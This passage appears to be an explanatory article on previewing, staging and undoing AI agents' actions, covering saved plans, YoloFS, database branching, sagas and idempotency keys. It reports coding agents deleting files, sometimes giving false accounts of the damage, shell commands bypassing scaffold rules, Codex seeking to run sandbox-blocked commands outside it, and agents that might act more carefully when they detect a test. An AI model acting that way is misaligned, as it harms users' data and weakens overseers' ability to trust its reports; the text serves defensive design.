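Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls if the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. In one run, the agent covered all four phases but tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code, so it scored 3/4 for order. Its overall score was about 0.91 if it added no other phases, but its patch did not fix the bug.

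Compliance varied between models and was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. But in all these runs the plan was just text in the model's instructions, and no software enforced it.

Plans can also be too general for a reviewer to spot a mistake. A reviewer might approve "Merge accounts with the same name and address" and see the problem only in a list of the actual merges, where two customers named Peter Lang both have active subscriptions and pay with different cards.

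### Why the real run can differ from the preview

If the company previews its merges in the morning and runs them in the afternoon, customers will have placed orders and changed addresses in between. HashiCorp warns Terraform users that changes made after a plan is created can alter its final effect. *RIVA* (2026) lists common causes of such changes in cloud systems, including emergency repairs, automatic scaling and faults that leave a new resource with missing settings but raise no error.

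A preview also covers only the systems that took part in it. The database can list every row that a merge would change, but it can't show that a closed account will trigger a farewell message from a separate marketing program. It also can't show whether a bank will accept a refund or how a customer will respond.

Running the agent a second time adds another source of error, because the agent may make different calls. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools averaged 0.87 similarity between runs. The arguments averaged 0.69 overlap, and 0.52 on ambiguous tasks. The runs used the models' usual random sampling, and the newest models date from 2025.

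Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as a date written in another format, and they did not predict whether the task succeeded. They still matter for approval, because a reviewer who approves a $60 refund to one card has not approved whatever refund the agent chooses next time.

An agent might also act differently if it recognises the preview as a test. Invented customer names or a tool labelled "simulate" could reveal this. If the agent is more careful in the preview than in the live run, a preview that shows no problems will make people trust the agent too much.

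### Saving the change and executing exactly that

Leaving the agent out of the second run avoids differences between the two runs. The preview saves the exact change, a reviewer approves it, and ordinary software carries it out. Terraform works this way when the user saves a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, apply then performs the saved operations without making a new plan.

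Terraform's apply command doesn't ask for confirmation when it receives a saved plan file, because it treats the file as approval. An agent that can both save a plan and run apply can therefore approve its own work, so the company should only let it save plans. HashiCorp's hosted service requires someone to confirm each saved plan before the service applies it.

Terraform rejects a saved plan if its record of the resources, called the state, has changed since the plan was saved. A reply to *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum describes the check. Each saved state has a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a serial number that increases with every new state. The plan stores both, and Terraform applies the plan only if both match the latest state. The check can miss changes made outside Terraform, such as a manual change to a server, because they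 don't create a new saved state.

For the account merge, the company can avoid that gap by comparing the live records themselves:

```
preview(old_account, kept_account):
    start  = read both accounts and all records linked to them
    writes = list every database change the merge needs
    save plan {start, writes}

execute(plan):
    if no reviewer approved this exact plan: refuse
    open a transaction and lock these records
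    now = read both accounts and all records linked to them
    if now differs from plan.start: cancel and refuse
    make the changes in plan.writes and no others
    commit
```

The comparison has to happen inside the transaction, after the lock. Otherwise a customer could place an order between the comparison and the merge. The comparison also has to cover everything the preview relied on, plus any relevant records created since. If the company compared only the old orders, it would miss a new one and might delete that order's account.

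Saving a separate plan for each pair of accounts limits how many merges the software refuses. If each pair has a 1% chance of changing before the afternoon, the software will refuse about 20 of the 2,000 merges and carry out the rest. If it checked a single version number for the whole database instead, one new order anywhere would block every merge. Some refusals will come from the merges themselves. For example, a customer with three accounts needs two merges into the same account, and the first merge makes the plan for the second out of date.

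In the Langs' case, the preview shows the reviewer both accounts while both still exist, which an audit after the merge could not do. But if the reviewer approves the mistaken merge and neither account changes, the software will carry it out, because the comparison checks only whether the plan is out of date.

The company can save the refunds and emails in the same way, so that each card, amount, recipient and text is set before anyone approves them. But it can't control what happens after approval. An email that says "we have refunded $60" is wrong if the payment provider declines the refund, so the company has to wait for the provider's answer before sending it. When later steps depend on changes to the company's own systems, the agent can instead run the real commands on a copy of those systems and continue from the results.

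## Letting the agent work on a staged copy

In a staging environment, an agent runs real commands and gets real results while the original files or records stay unchanged. The agent can therefore continue where a dry run would stop because it needs a value that does not exist yet. When the agent finishes, a reviewer compares the copy with the original and commits or discards the changes.

Copying a whole disk or database for every task would be slow, so many staging systems use copy-on-write. The staged copy starts out empty, and at first the agent reads every file from the original. When the agent first changes a file, the system copies that file, changes its copy, and uses the changed version whenever the agent opens the file again. If a project has 100,000 files and the agent edits three, the system stores only three extra files.

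### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report bugs. In 207 reports, an agent did harm or someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The percentages that follow are based on the 207, excluding any that lack the relevant detail.

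Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The damage was unrecoverable in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. In one case, a user lost 110 legal documents stored in the cloud. The agent copied the empty placeholders on the disk instead of the documents themselves, then deleted the originals.

In 68% of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but this figure is probably too high, because people who never notice a missing file can't report it. The reports also don't show how often such damage occurs, since few people write about a run that went well.

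In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands bypassed the rules that the agent's scaffold applied to its own file tools. Blocking the `rm` command, for instance, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. But both go through the file system, so a safeguard there can catch the deletion whichever command causes it.

### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the ordinary disk. Every command the agent runs uses YoloFS as its whole disk, so the agent has no direct path to the real files.

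When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and records in a map that its path now leads to the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty and leaves the real file alone. A rename changes only the map, so even a very large file needs no copying. YoloFS also adds each change to the map to a journal. Simplified, the journal for two commands might look like this:

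```
stage     src/main.c  ->  stored file 1
rename    notes.txt   ->  docs/notes.txt
snapshot  1
delete    README.md
snapshot  2
```

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. The entries between two markers show what one command did, and YoloFS gives the agent a summary of the files created, changed and deleted. In this example, the agent would learn that its second command deleted the README file. If the deletion was a mistake, the agent can return to snapshot 1. YoloFS then rebuilds the map by replaying the journal up to that marker. It keeps older versions of staged files for this purpose, and keeps the abandoned entries so that the user can see what the agent tried.

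At the end, the user reviews the net differences between the staged and real files. If the user commits, YoloFS moves the stored files into place and carries out the deletions and renames. If the user aborts, it clears the store and the journal. YoloFS rejects commit requests from the agent's own processes, so the agent can't approve its own work.

All this adds very little computing time. Zhong and colleagues measured YoloFS's read and write speeds within 2% of Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a realistic test that repeatedly edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

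### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. For example, a program that should only check code for errors also deletes source files. In some tasks the agent could read the harmful script, while in others the damage came from a compiled program or from a script several steps removed from the command. They compared Claude Code with YoloFS to four ordinary coding agents, including Claude Code alone, without telling any of the agents to look for damage.

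They also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or searching, and counted how often the agent needed the user's permission to continue.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | Permission requests per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8, left it staged in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
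| Codex | Asked the user in 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Did the damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's result on the first set is less reassuring than it looks. The sandbox blocked the commands, but Codex then asked for permission to run them outside it. The request showed only the command, not the hidden damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

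YoloFS reduced permission requests because changes inside the project need no approval while they are staged. It requested permission only for files elsewhere on the machine. However, the count includes only requests that paused the agent, so it leaves out the final review, when the user now has to check the changes. A script answered all the requests, so the experiment also did not measure how carefully people would review the changes.

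In the eight successful cases, the damage clearly didn't fit the task. After a code formatter deleted two documents, Claude returned to the previous snapshot, read the script and concluded that it was destructive. But the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. An agent would probably miss more in a summary that lists thousands of changed files.

### Damage that looks like part of the job

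In the other three cases, Claude saw the damage and accepted it. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder, then deleted the original folder. Claude noted the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. An installation script replaced the project's settings and its file of private configuration values with defaults, and Claude judged the new contents safe and expected. A program meant to repair configuration files reset two of them, and Claude took the resets for legitimate fixes.

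YoloFS had given Claude an accurate list of changes each time, but the list could not show whether the user wanted them. Deleting the source folder might be right for one deployment and disastrous for another, and neither the task nor the list specified what the user expected to keep.

Zhong and colleagues call these cases user-correctable because the changes were still staged and the user could have rejected them. No user reviewed the changes, so we don't know how many people would have rejected them. Someone who knows the project would probably notice a missing source folder, but might well overlook one changed value in a settings file.

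An agent's review of its own changes is likely to be weakest when the agent has misunderstood the task from the start. In 76 of the 290 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Such an agent would take the deletions in its summary as a sign of success. An agent that had merged the two Peter Langs on a staged copy would also see the result it wanted, so the reviewer needs evidence the agent did not use for its decision, such as the Langs' separate cards.

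### Staging a database

YoloFS stages files, but not changes that a command makes to a database on another machine. The company needs a staged copy of the database for its account merge.

*Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, developed for testing agents. It splits each table into a base table, which holds the real data, and a changes table, which holds what the agent writes. A view, a stored query that behaves like a table, combines the two and takes the original table's name. When the agent merges two accounts, for example, the database redirects the writes to the changes table and labels each one with the session and operation it came from. The agent then sees the merged account through the view, while the base table still has both originals. A reviewer can look in the changes table to find everything the agent did.

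Some databases have built-in copy-on-write branches. A branch is a separate version of the database that shares all unchanged data with the version it came from. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) explains how two of these databases work. Neon keeps a log of every change, so a new branch only has to mark a point in the log and record its own changes from there. Dolt stores data as a tree of blocks and names each block by a code computed from its contents. An update replaces only the blocks between the changed rows and the top of the tree. Dolt can therefore compare two branches efficiently.

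Comparing branches matters a great deal for review. Of the production systems Ang and colleagues examined, only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches. Neon supported neither, so a company that stages work on Neon needs another way to list the changes and move them to the live database.

Ang and colleagues also tested how well these systems handle agents that try many alternatives at once. No system completed all five workloads within the two hours allowed for each. In the software development workload, Neon finished only 25 of 100 steps because its service allowed only 20 active branches. Dolt completed that workload, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's in some tests. These limits affect agents that explore hundreds of alternatives, whereas the account merge needs only one branch. However, *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) found that agents on Neon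 created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

### Keeping the agent out of production

Software teams usually have a development database for building and testing, and a production database for real customers. The separation protects customers only if the agent cannot write to production. If the agent has a working production password, a command with the wrong server address can change the live data.

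*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) proposes enforcing this through permissions. The agent can create and change branches, but it has no direct access to the underlying storage and cannot merge into the main branch, which holds the production data. A person has to do that, or the company can instead require a program to test the branch and approve the merge.

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Bauplan, a company that sells a data platform. A job there may rebuild several related tables. If it failed halfway on the production branch, users would see a mixture of new and old tables. Bauplan instead runs each job on a temporary branch and merges all the tables at once if the job succeeds. Bauplan reports that creating a branch takes at most about 80 milliseconds in 95% of cases, even with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week.

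Even when merging requires permission, a bad state can reach production. Sheng and colleagues found one way this can happen by searching a simplified formal model of their system for failures. When a job fails, its half-finished branch stays open so that people can investigate. A second agent can start a new branch from it and later merge that branch into production, along with the half-finished tables. The person who approves such a merge needs to know where the branch started as well as what the second agent changed.

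### Copying a whole machine

Many tasks involve files, a database and running programs together, and copying only one of them can cause errors. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries out different database layouts from a Python program. If the system copies only the database, the program still has the old layout in memory. If it copies only the program, both copies stay connected to the same database, and changes from one experiment affect the other.

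A partial copy can also leave out the most important change. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a repair task that kept an agent's progress in a small database outside the code project. They stopped the work partway and had new agents continue it. Agents given only the saved code changes failed all five attempts, while agents given a snapshot of the whole machine succeeded in four of five. A reviewer who looked only at the code changes would have missed the database too. The test is tiny, and Graviet works for Daytona, which supplied the snapshot system.

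Whole-machine staging usually takes place in a sandbox, an isolated machine with its own files and programs. Until recently, saving a sandbox's complete state was too slow to do after every step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that an average step in a set of bug-fixing tasks changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the data in memory. The system it describes saves only those changes. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model anyway, and returning to a snapshot takes about 2 milliseconds. Two existing sandboxes needed roughly 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to return. At DeltaBox's speed, a scaffold could take a snapshot after every tool call.

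An agent may not make good use of snapshots, even when they are fast. Graviet and Shah tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, with the same total amount of text in each setup. It solved 17 of 25 attempts when it started over after each failure, but only six when it continued from promising snapshots. The snapshots preserved earlier mistakes, and each new agent had to work out what the previous one had been doing. So snapshots are useful for examining and discarding a bad step, but starting again may be the better way to finish a task made up mostly of files.

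### What a copy cannot contain

A staged copy can include only what the company can copy, which excludes outside services such as payment providers. If an agent working on the copy requests a refund from a payment provider with the company's live key, the provider will make a real refund. The company therefore has to remove live keys from the copy and hold real payments and emails in a commit gate. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues suggest that either outside services offer versions that agents can branch or developers imitate the services with recorded or predicted replies. Those replies have the same limits here as in a dry run.

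Because discarding a copy cannot undo a disclosure, YoloFS handles sensitive reads separately. When a command tries to open a file the user has not yet made a rule for, such as a private login key, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file, the operation and the program. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. A branch of a production database also risks disclosure, because it gives the agent every customer's real details.

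The company could avoid this by using a small development database with invented customers. But that database is unlikely to include a father and son with the same name and address, so a faulty merge rule might pass every test. Replacing real names with random ones could hide the problem in the same way. The company has to choose between protecting its customers' data and testing on the unusual cases that are most likely to go wrong. It could compromise by branching the real data and preventing the agent's sandbox from connecting to anything except the model, though the model's provider would still receive whatever records the agent reads.

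No customers use the copy, either, so the younger Peter Lang cannot log in and discover that his account is gone. A merge that locks the accounts table for two minutes does no harm on a branch, but on the live site it could stop customers from placing orders. Published speed tests don't help much here, since *BranchBench* (Ang et al.) assumed that nobody else was using the database.

### When the original changes before the merge

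While the agent works and the reviewer reads, other people continue to change the real system. Git deals with this by comparing three versions: the common starting point, the agent's copy and the current original. If only one side changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both sides changed it differently, Git reports a conflict for someone to resolve.

Such conflicts are common in agents' code. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 pull requests (code changes proposed for review before merging) by coding agents and found that 27.7% conflicted with the current code. The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, so the rate for all agent work may be quite different. About 10% of the smallest changes, with a median of two changed lines, had conflicts, compared with nearly 30% of those with a median of 25.

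Agents' changes also conflict with each other. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) reports attempts to merge pairs of agent pull requests that were open in the same project at the same time. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent, such as two from Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. In more than a quarter of the conflicting files, one agent had changed the file and the other had deleted it.

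These figures count only conflicts in the text. Xu and colleagues describe two other kinds that Git cannot detect. In a build conflict, the text merges cleanly but the program no longer compiles, for example because one agent changed how a function works and another added a call to the old version. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but the two changes are based on contradictory assumptions. A clean merge therefore doesn't prove that the combined result works, so the reviewer should test again after merging.

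Conflicts can be much rarer when programs generate the data. Sheng and colleagues recorded about ten conflicts per 100,000 attempted merges at Bauplan. Jobs there build tables from code, and a conflict arises only if two people or agents change the same code. The company in the running example can't expect a rate that low, because its customers change their own records all day.

Some staging systems leave conflicts to the user or to other software. YoloFS replaces the original file with the staged one when the user commits, so the commit could overwrite any edits a developer made by hand in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools. Dong and colleagues describe another file system, BranchFS, which accepts only the first branch to commit. This suits several agents trying different solutions to one problem, when the user needs only one result.

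Databases can have semantic conflicts too. Suppose the agent deletes a duplicate account on the branch, and the customer then uses that account to place an order on the live site. A merge that compares individual records would find no conflict, because the agent deleted an account record and the customer added an order record. The merge would leave an order with no account, unless the database has a rule against this.

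The company can avoid this by saving each pair's changes from the branch as a separate plan and applying each plan with the same lock and comparison used after a dry run. The longer the review takes, the more plans go out of date. If 2% of the pairs change each day, about 190 of the 2,000 plans will be out of date after five days. The agent then has to redo those merges on a fresh copy, and someone has to review them again.

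## Undoing actions already taken

Once the company commits its merges to the live database, it can no longer correct a mistake by discarding a staged copy. It has to roll the live system back to a snapshot or compensate for the mistake with a new action. Rollback requires a saved state and control over the system, which the company has for its own database but not for the payment provider's system. Compensation can work across several organisations, but each step needs a suitable counter-action, and the other organisation may refuse it.

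### When a rollback erases someone else's work

Restoring an old snapshot also erases whatever people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. They made an edit themselves to stand in for the agent's, sometimes added a later edit by a colleague, and then tried three ways to remove the agent's edit. Each test gave the same result on four versions of the file with different characters and line endings.

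| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removed the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit, kept the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

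Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests that included a later edit. The three-way merge, which works like Git's, could separate the two edits when they were in different places. When they overlapped, it left the decision to a person.

The same thing happened in SQLite, the small database from the earlier tool examples. In two trials, the agent's tool created a table, another user added a row, and the usual undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed despite the lost row.

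For changes to existing records, Waghmare and Sufi used an undo that first checks whether the agent's value is still there. For one of the company's accounts, it might look like this:

```
UPDATE accounts
SET    address = '4 Mill Lane'        -- value before the agent's change
WHERE  id = 1207
  AND  address = '9 Mill Lane'        -- value the agent wrote
```

If the customer has since entered a third address, no record matches and the database changes nothing. In the trials, this undo restored the old value when other users had edited only other records, and kept the newer value when someone had edited the same record.

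A soft reset, Git's usual way to undo a commit (a saved version), moves the branch back one commit without changing the files. It worked in ordinary cases but failed in two others. When the agent's commit completed a merge, the reset kept the combined files but didn't restore Git's record that a merge was in progress, so committing again would save those files without a link to the branch they came from. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. Checking which commit was the latest before resetting prevented the second failure.

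Even closing a browser tab can be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox recovered the text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a formatted editor that had not saved it, but recovered text from a page that saved a copy at every change. The browsers ran under different conditions, which may explain some of the differences between them.

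These tests were small and used hand-picked cases, and nobody edited anything during the recovery itself. They show how an undo can fail, but not how often. They give the company good reason to reverse each wrong merge separately, after checking that the affected records have not changed, instead of restoring the whole database.

### Sagas: a counter-step for every step

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave compensation its standard form in a 1987 paper called *Sagas*. As Chang and Geng explain in *SagaLLM* (2025), a saga divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each step Tᵢ with a counter-step Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs

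Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

in that order. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A trip planner, for example, would cancel the hotel before the flight that determined the hotel's dates.

A saga avoids keeping every system locked for the whole job, but this lets other people see and act on partial results before the job is finished. For example, a customer may spend a refund before the company tries to take it back.

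Suppose the agent has mistaken the younger Peter Lang's $60 payment for a double charge. The company could write the refund as this saga:

| Step | Action | Counter-step |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Mark the payment as refunded in the customer database | C₁: Mark it as paid again |
| T₂ | Refund $60 through the payment provider | C₂: Charge the card $60 |
| T₃ | Record the refund in the company's accounts | C₃: Add an entry that reverses it |
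| T₄ | End the duplicate subscription | C₄: Reopen the subscription |

The first three steps succeed. At T₄, the subscription system refuses because the son used his subscription that morning. The software starts to undo the job:

```
T1  done
T2  done
T3  done
T4  refused: subscription in use
C3  done
C2  declined: card expired
    stop and alert a person
```

The son now has both the $60 and his subscription. The accounts are also wrong, because C₃ has reversed the refund entry even though the customer still has the money. Running C₁ would make the customer database wrong too. The software could have retried C₂ after a network fault, but it can't renew an expired card. A person has to correct the accounts and decide whether to ask the son for the money or write it off. To make this possible, the saga must record which steps and counter-steps succeeded.

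If the company had tried to end the subscription first, it would have avoided most of this trouble, because the refusal would have come before any money moved. In general, the step that is hardest to undo should come last. The email to the customer should therefore come last too, behind a commit gate, because it has no real counter-step.

A saga also needs something to trigger its counter-steps. Here, the subscription system happened to detect a problem. If all four steps had succeeded, the saga would have ended normally with a wrong refund, and the counter-steps would have been useless until someone found the mistake.

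### Sagas for AI agents

Chang and Geng designed SagaLLM to apply this method to groups of AI agents. For each operation, it records the inputs, the outputs, the agent's reasons, the counter-action and any dependencies on other operations, so that it can undo only the operations affected by a problem. Separate validation agents check each result, and after a serious failure the system runs the necessary counter-actions. In the travel example, if a flight is unavailable, the system cancels the hotel and train bookings that depend on it, pays any cancellation fees and replans that part of the trip.

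The records matter because a model can lose track of its earlier commitments. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, Claude 3.7 planned a family Thanksgiving dinner, then adjusted the plan when a flight was delayed by three hours. The new plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive, and moved dinner past its deadline, although the instructions ruled out all three. SagaLLM stored the constraints outside the conversation and gave two validation agents only the facts they needed. This case supports keeping a separate record, but it involved no real bookings, so it doesn't show how often a cancellation would succeed.

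### Acting first and checking afterwards

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should often check what an agent has done instead of approving each action beforehand, because a result is usually easier to judge than the code or command that would produce it. The paper compares this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accepts that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

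An agent that acts without approval will make some mistakes, so GoEX lets the user undo the agent's actions where possible. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it.

GoEX finds an undo in different ways for different systems:

- For an online service, it looks for a known reverse call in a table. If there is none, it asks a model to write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time.
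- For a database, it can hold a transaction open until the user commits or cancels it. This gives a reliable undo, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, it can commit immediately and ask a model for a reverse command.
- For files, it can use Git to return to an earlier version, or again ask a model for a reverse command.

GoEX tests a model's command for undoing a database action before relying on it. Copying a large database takes a lot of resources, so a model writes a separate, tiny one with the same structure, and GoEX runs the action and the undo command there. This test would catch a command that restores the wrong column, but it could miss unusual cases because its data is invented.

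GoEX is a design without measurements, but *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on undo procedures written by models. In 600 tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had to improve an agent's own tools and settings and write a way to undo each change. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 failed the recovery test. A common difficulty is that the undo needs a saved copy of the old value, such as a 30-second time limit that the agent has raised to 60.

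Asking the model to try again repaired none of the 197 failures when it had only the original recovery commands. Those commands covered settings and instructions but not, for instance, files or the order of components. When Sah, Jain and colleagues added the missing commands, the model repaired 142 of the 143 failures that needed them. So a company may gain more by building good undo commands into its tools than by asking a model to improvise them.

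Checking afterwards makes sense only if reviewers find mistakes while an undo still works. It suits a draft document that its author will read that afternoon, but not the account merges, because a reviewer will see little sign of a mistake in a merged account.

### Undoing any repair that makes things worse

Some systems can measure whether an action helped, so software can decide when to undo it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents to repair failures in cloud services. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third attempts repairs, and an undo agent reverses repairs that make things worse.

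STRATUS scores the severity of a system's state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state. Afterwards, it commits the repair only if the severity has not risen, and otherwise restores the earlier state. For example, if a faulty software update raises severity from 15 to 30, the undo agent brings it back to 15.

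Under this rule, no completed repair attempt leaves the system's severity higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that every undo is exact. To get close to exact undo, STRATUS records each action and the state before it, then reverses the newest action first. It refuses actions that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. It also limits each attempt to 20 commands.

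Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The difference was large, though the sample was small. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. That result is less convincing because in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, and many real faults would not.

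The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. Customers who use the service while severity is at 30 still experience the outage, even if STRATUS undoes the update a minute later. And the score would not change after a wrong account merge, because the merge raises no alert and makes no machine unhealthy. To catch that mistake, the company would need a different test, such as a count of merged accounts with two active subscriptions.

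### Restoring the world while keeping the lesson

Rollback can also help an agent finish a task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of the agent's working folder and conversation record each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier snapshot and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the folder and the record from that snapshot and adds the note.

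Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, and after each submission the agent learns only the first one it has not met. A run fails if the agent gets stuck on the same requirement five times in a row. They also removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered.

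| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding, the agent just continues | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation record | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. Rewinding the agent's record but not its files leaves it with wrong information about what is in the folder. If both are rewound but the agent gets no note, it knows only what it knew the first time, so it is likely to repeat the mistake.

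One task asked the agent to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of them damaged for testing. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six. The agent that continued could not recreate them exactly. The agent that started over recovered the files each time but lost its repairs to the library, and failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, and used its note to avoid the bad setting.

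MettleBench probably favours rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewinding raised success by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%, while starting over reduced it to 70.8%. Graviet and Shah, by contrast, found that a small model did better by starting over than by continuing from snapshots. Their agents had to work out what a previous agent had been doing, whereas an agent in AgentRewind gets its own record back. Zhuang and colleagues also set no limit on the total amount of text, so their agents could make more attempts.

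A note can do harm if it describes a state that no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates lasting knowledge from claims about the present. Its system keeps the task's goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure, but takes the current state only from the restored snapshot. If the company rolled back the Langs' merge, the agent should remember that a shared name and address do not prove that two accounts belong to one person, but no longer treat the accounts as merged.

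In this system, the agent can request a rollback, but a separate review decides whether to carry it out. The review also runs at intervals in case the agent fails to notice that it is stuck. If the review approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest snapshot without the obstacle, so the agent loses as little good work as possible.

Yu and colleagues tested their method with three models on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions. The models' average success rates were 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5%, between 3.0 and 6.6 percentage points above the best competing method for each model. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, succeeded 67.9% of the time with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. Another rollback method, which went back about three times per task instead of once, succeeded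 only 53.5% of the time, so rolling back too readily can apparently do more harm than good.

In these experiments, the agent could restore everything that affected the result. AgentRewind restores only the working folder and cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service. This limit matters a lot for tasks that involve payments, because the agent can return to a point before the payment, but the money will still have been sent.

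### Why a restored agent may pay twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes because another service sends it a malformed reply. The scaffold restores the agent to a snapshot from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and pays again.

Banks and payment providers already use idempotency keys to avoid carrying out the same request twice. The caller attaches a key that identifies the action it wants, and the service stores the key with its reply. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored reply instead of repeating the action.

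The defence fails if the agent generates a new key after the restore. Ordinary programs can save and resend the same request, but a language model rewrites its request and may change the details. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, which made payments through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The restored agent paid twice in all ten trials, while an agent that ran without a restore never did. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions, including charges and emails, or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once.

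Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the snapshot. After a restore, a small model would compare each new request with the log. If only a reference number or time had changed, the software would return the earlier reply. If the recipient or amount had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of work. They have not tested this, and the model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related system, Crab, which gives a restored agent stored replies so that it does not repeat completed actions.

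Having ordinary software create the key is simpler. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) computes it from the task, the tool's name and the details of the call, so an identical call gets the same key even after a restart. But the key changes if the agent rewords the reason for a refund, and if a customer is owed two identical refunds, the service will treat the second as a repeat. For the company's full refunds, a key based on the original payment's number avoids both problems, because each payment should have only one such refund.

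### When the reply gets lost

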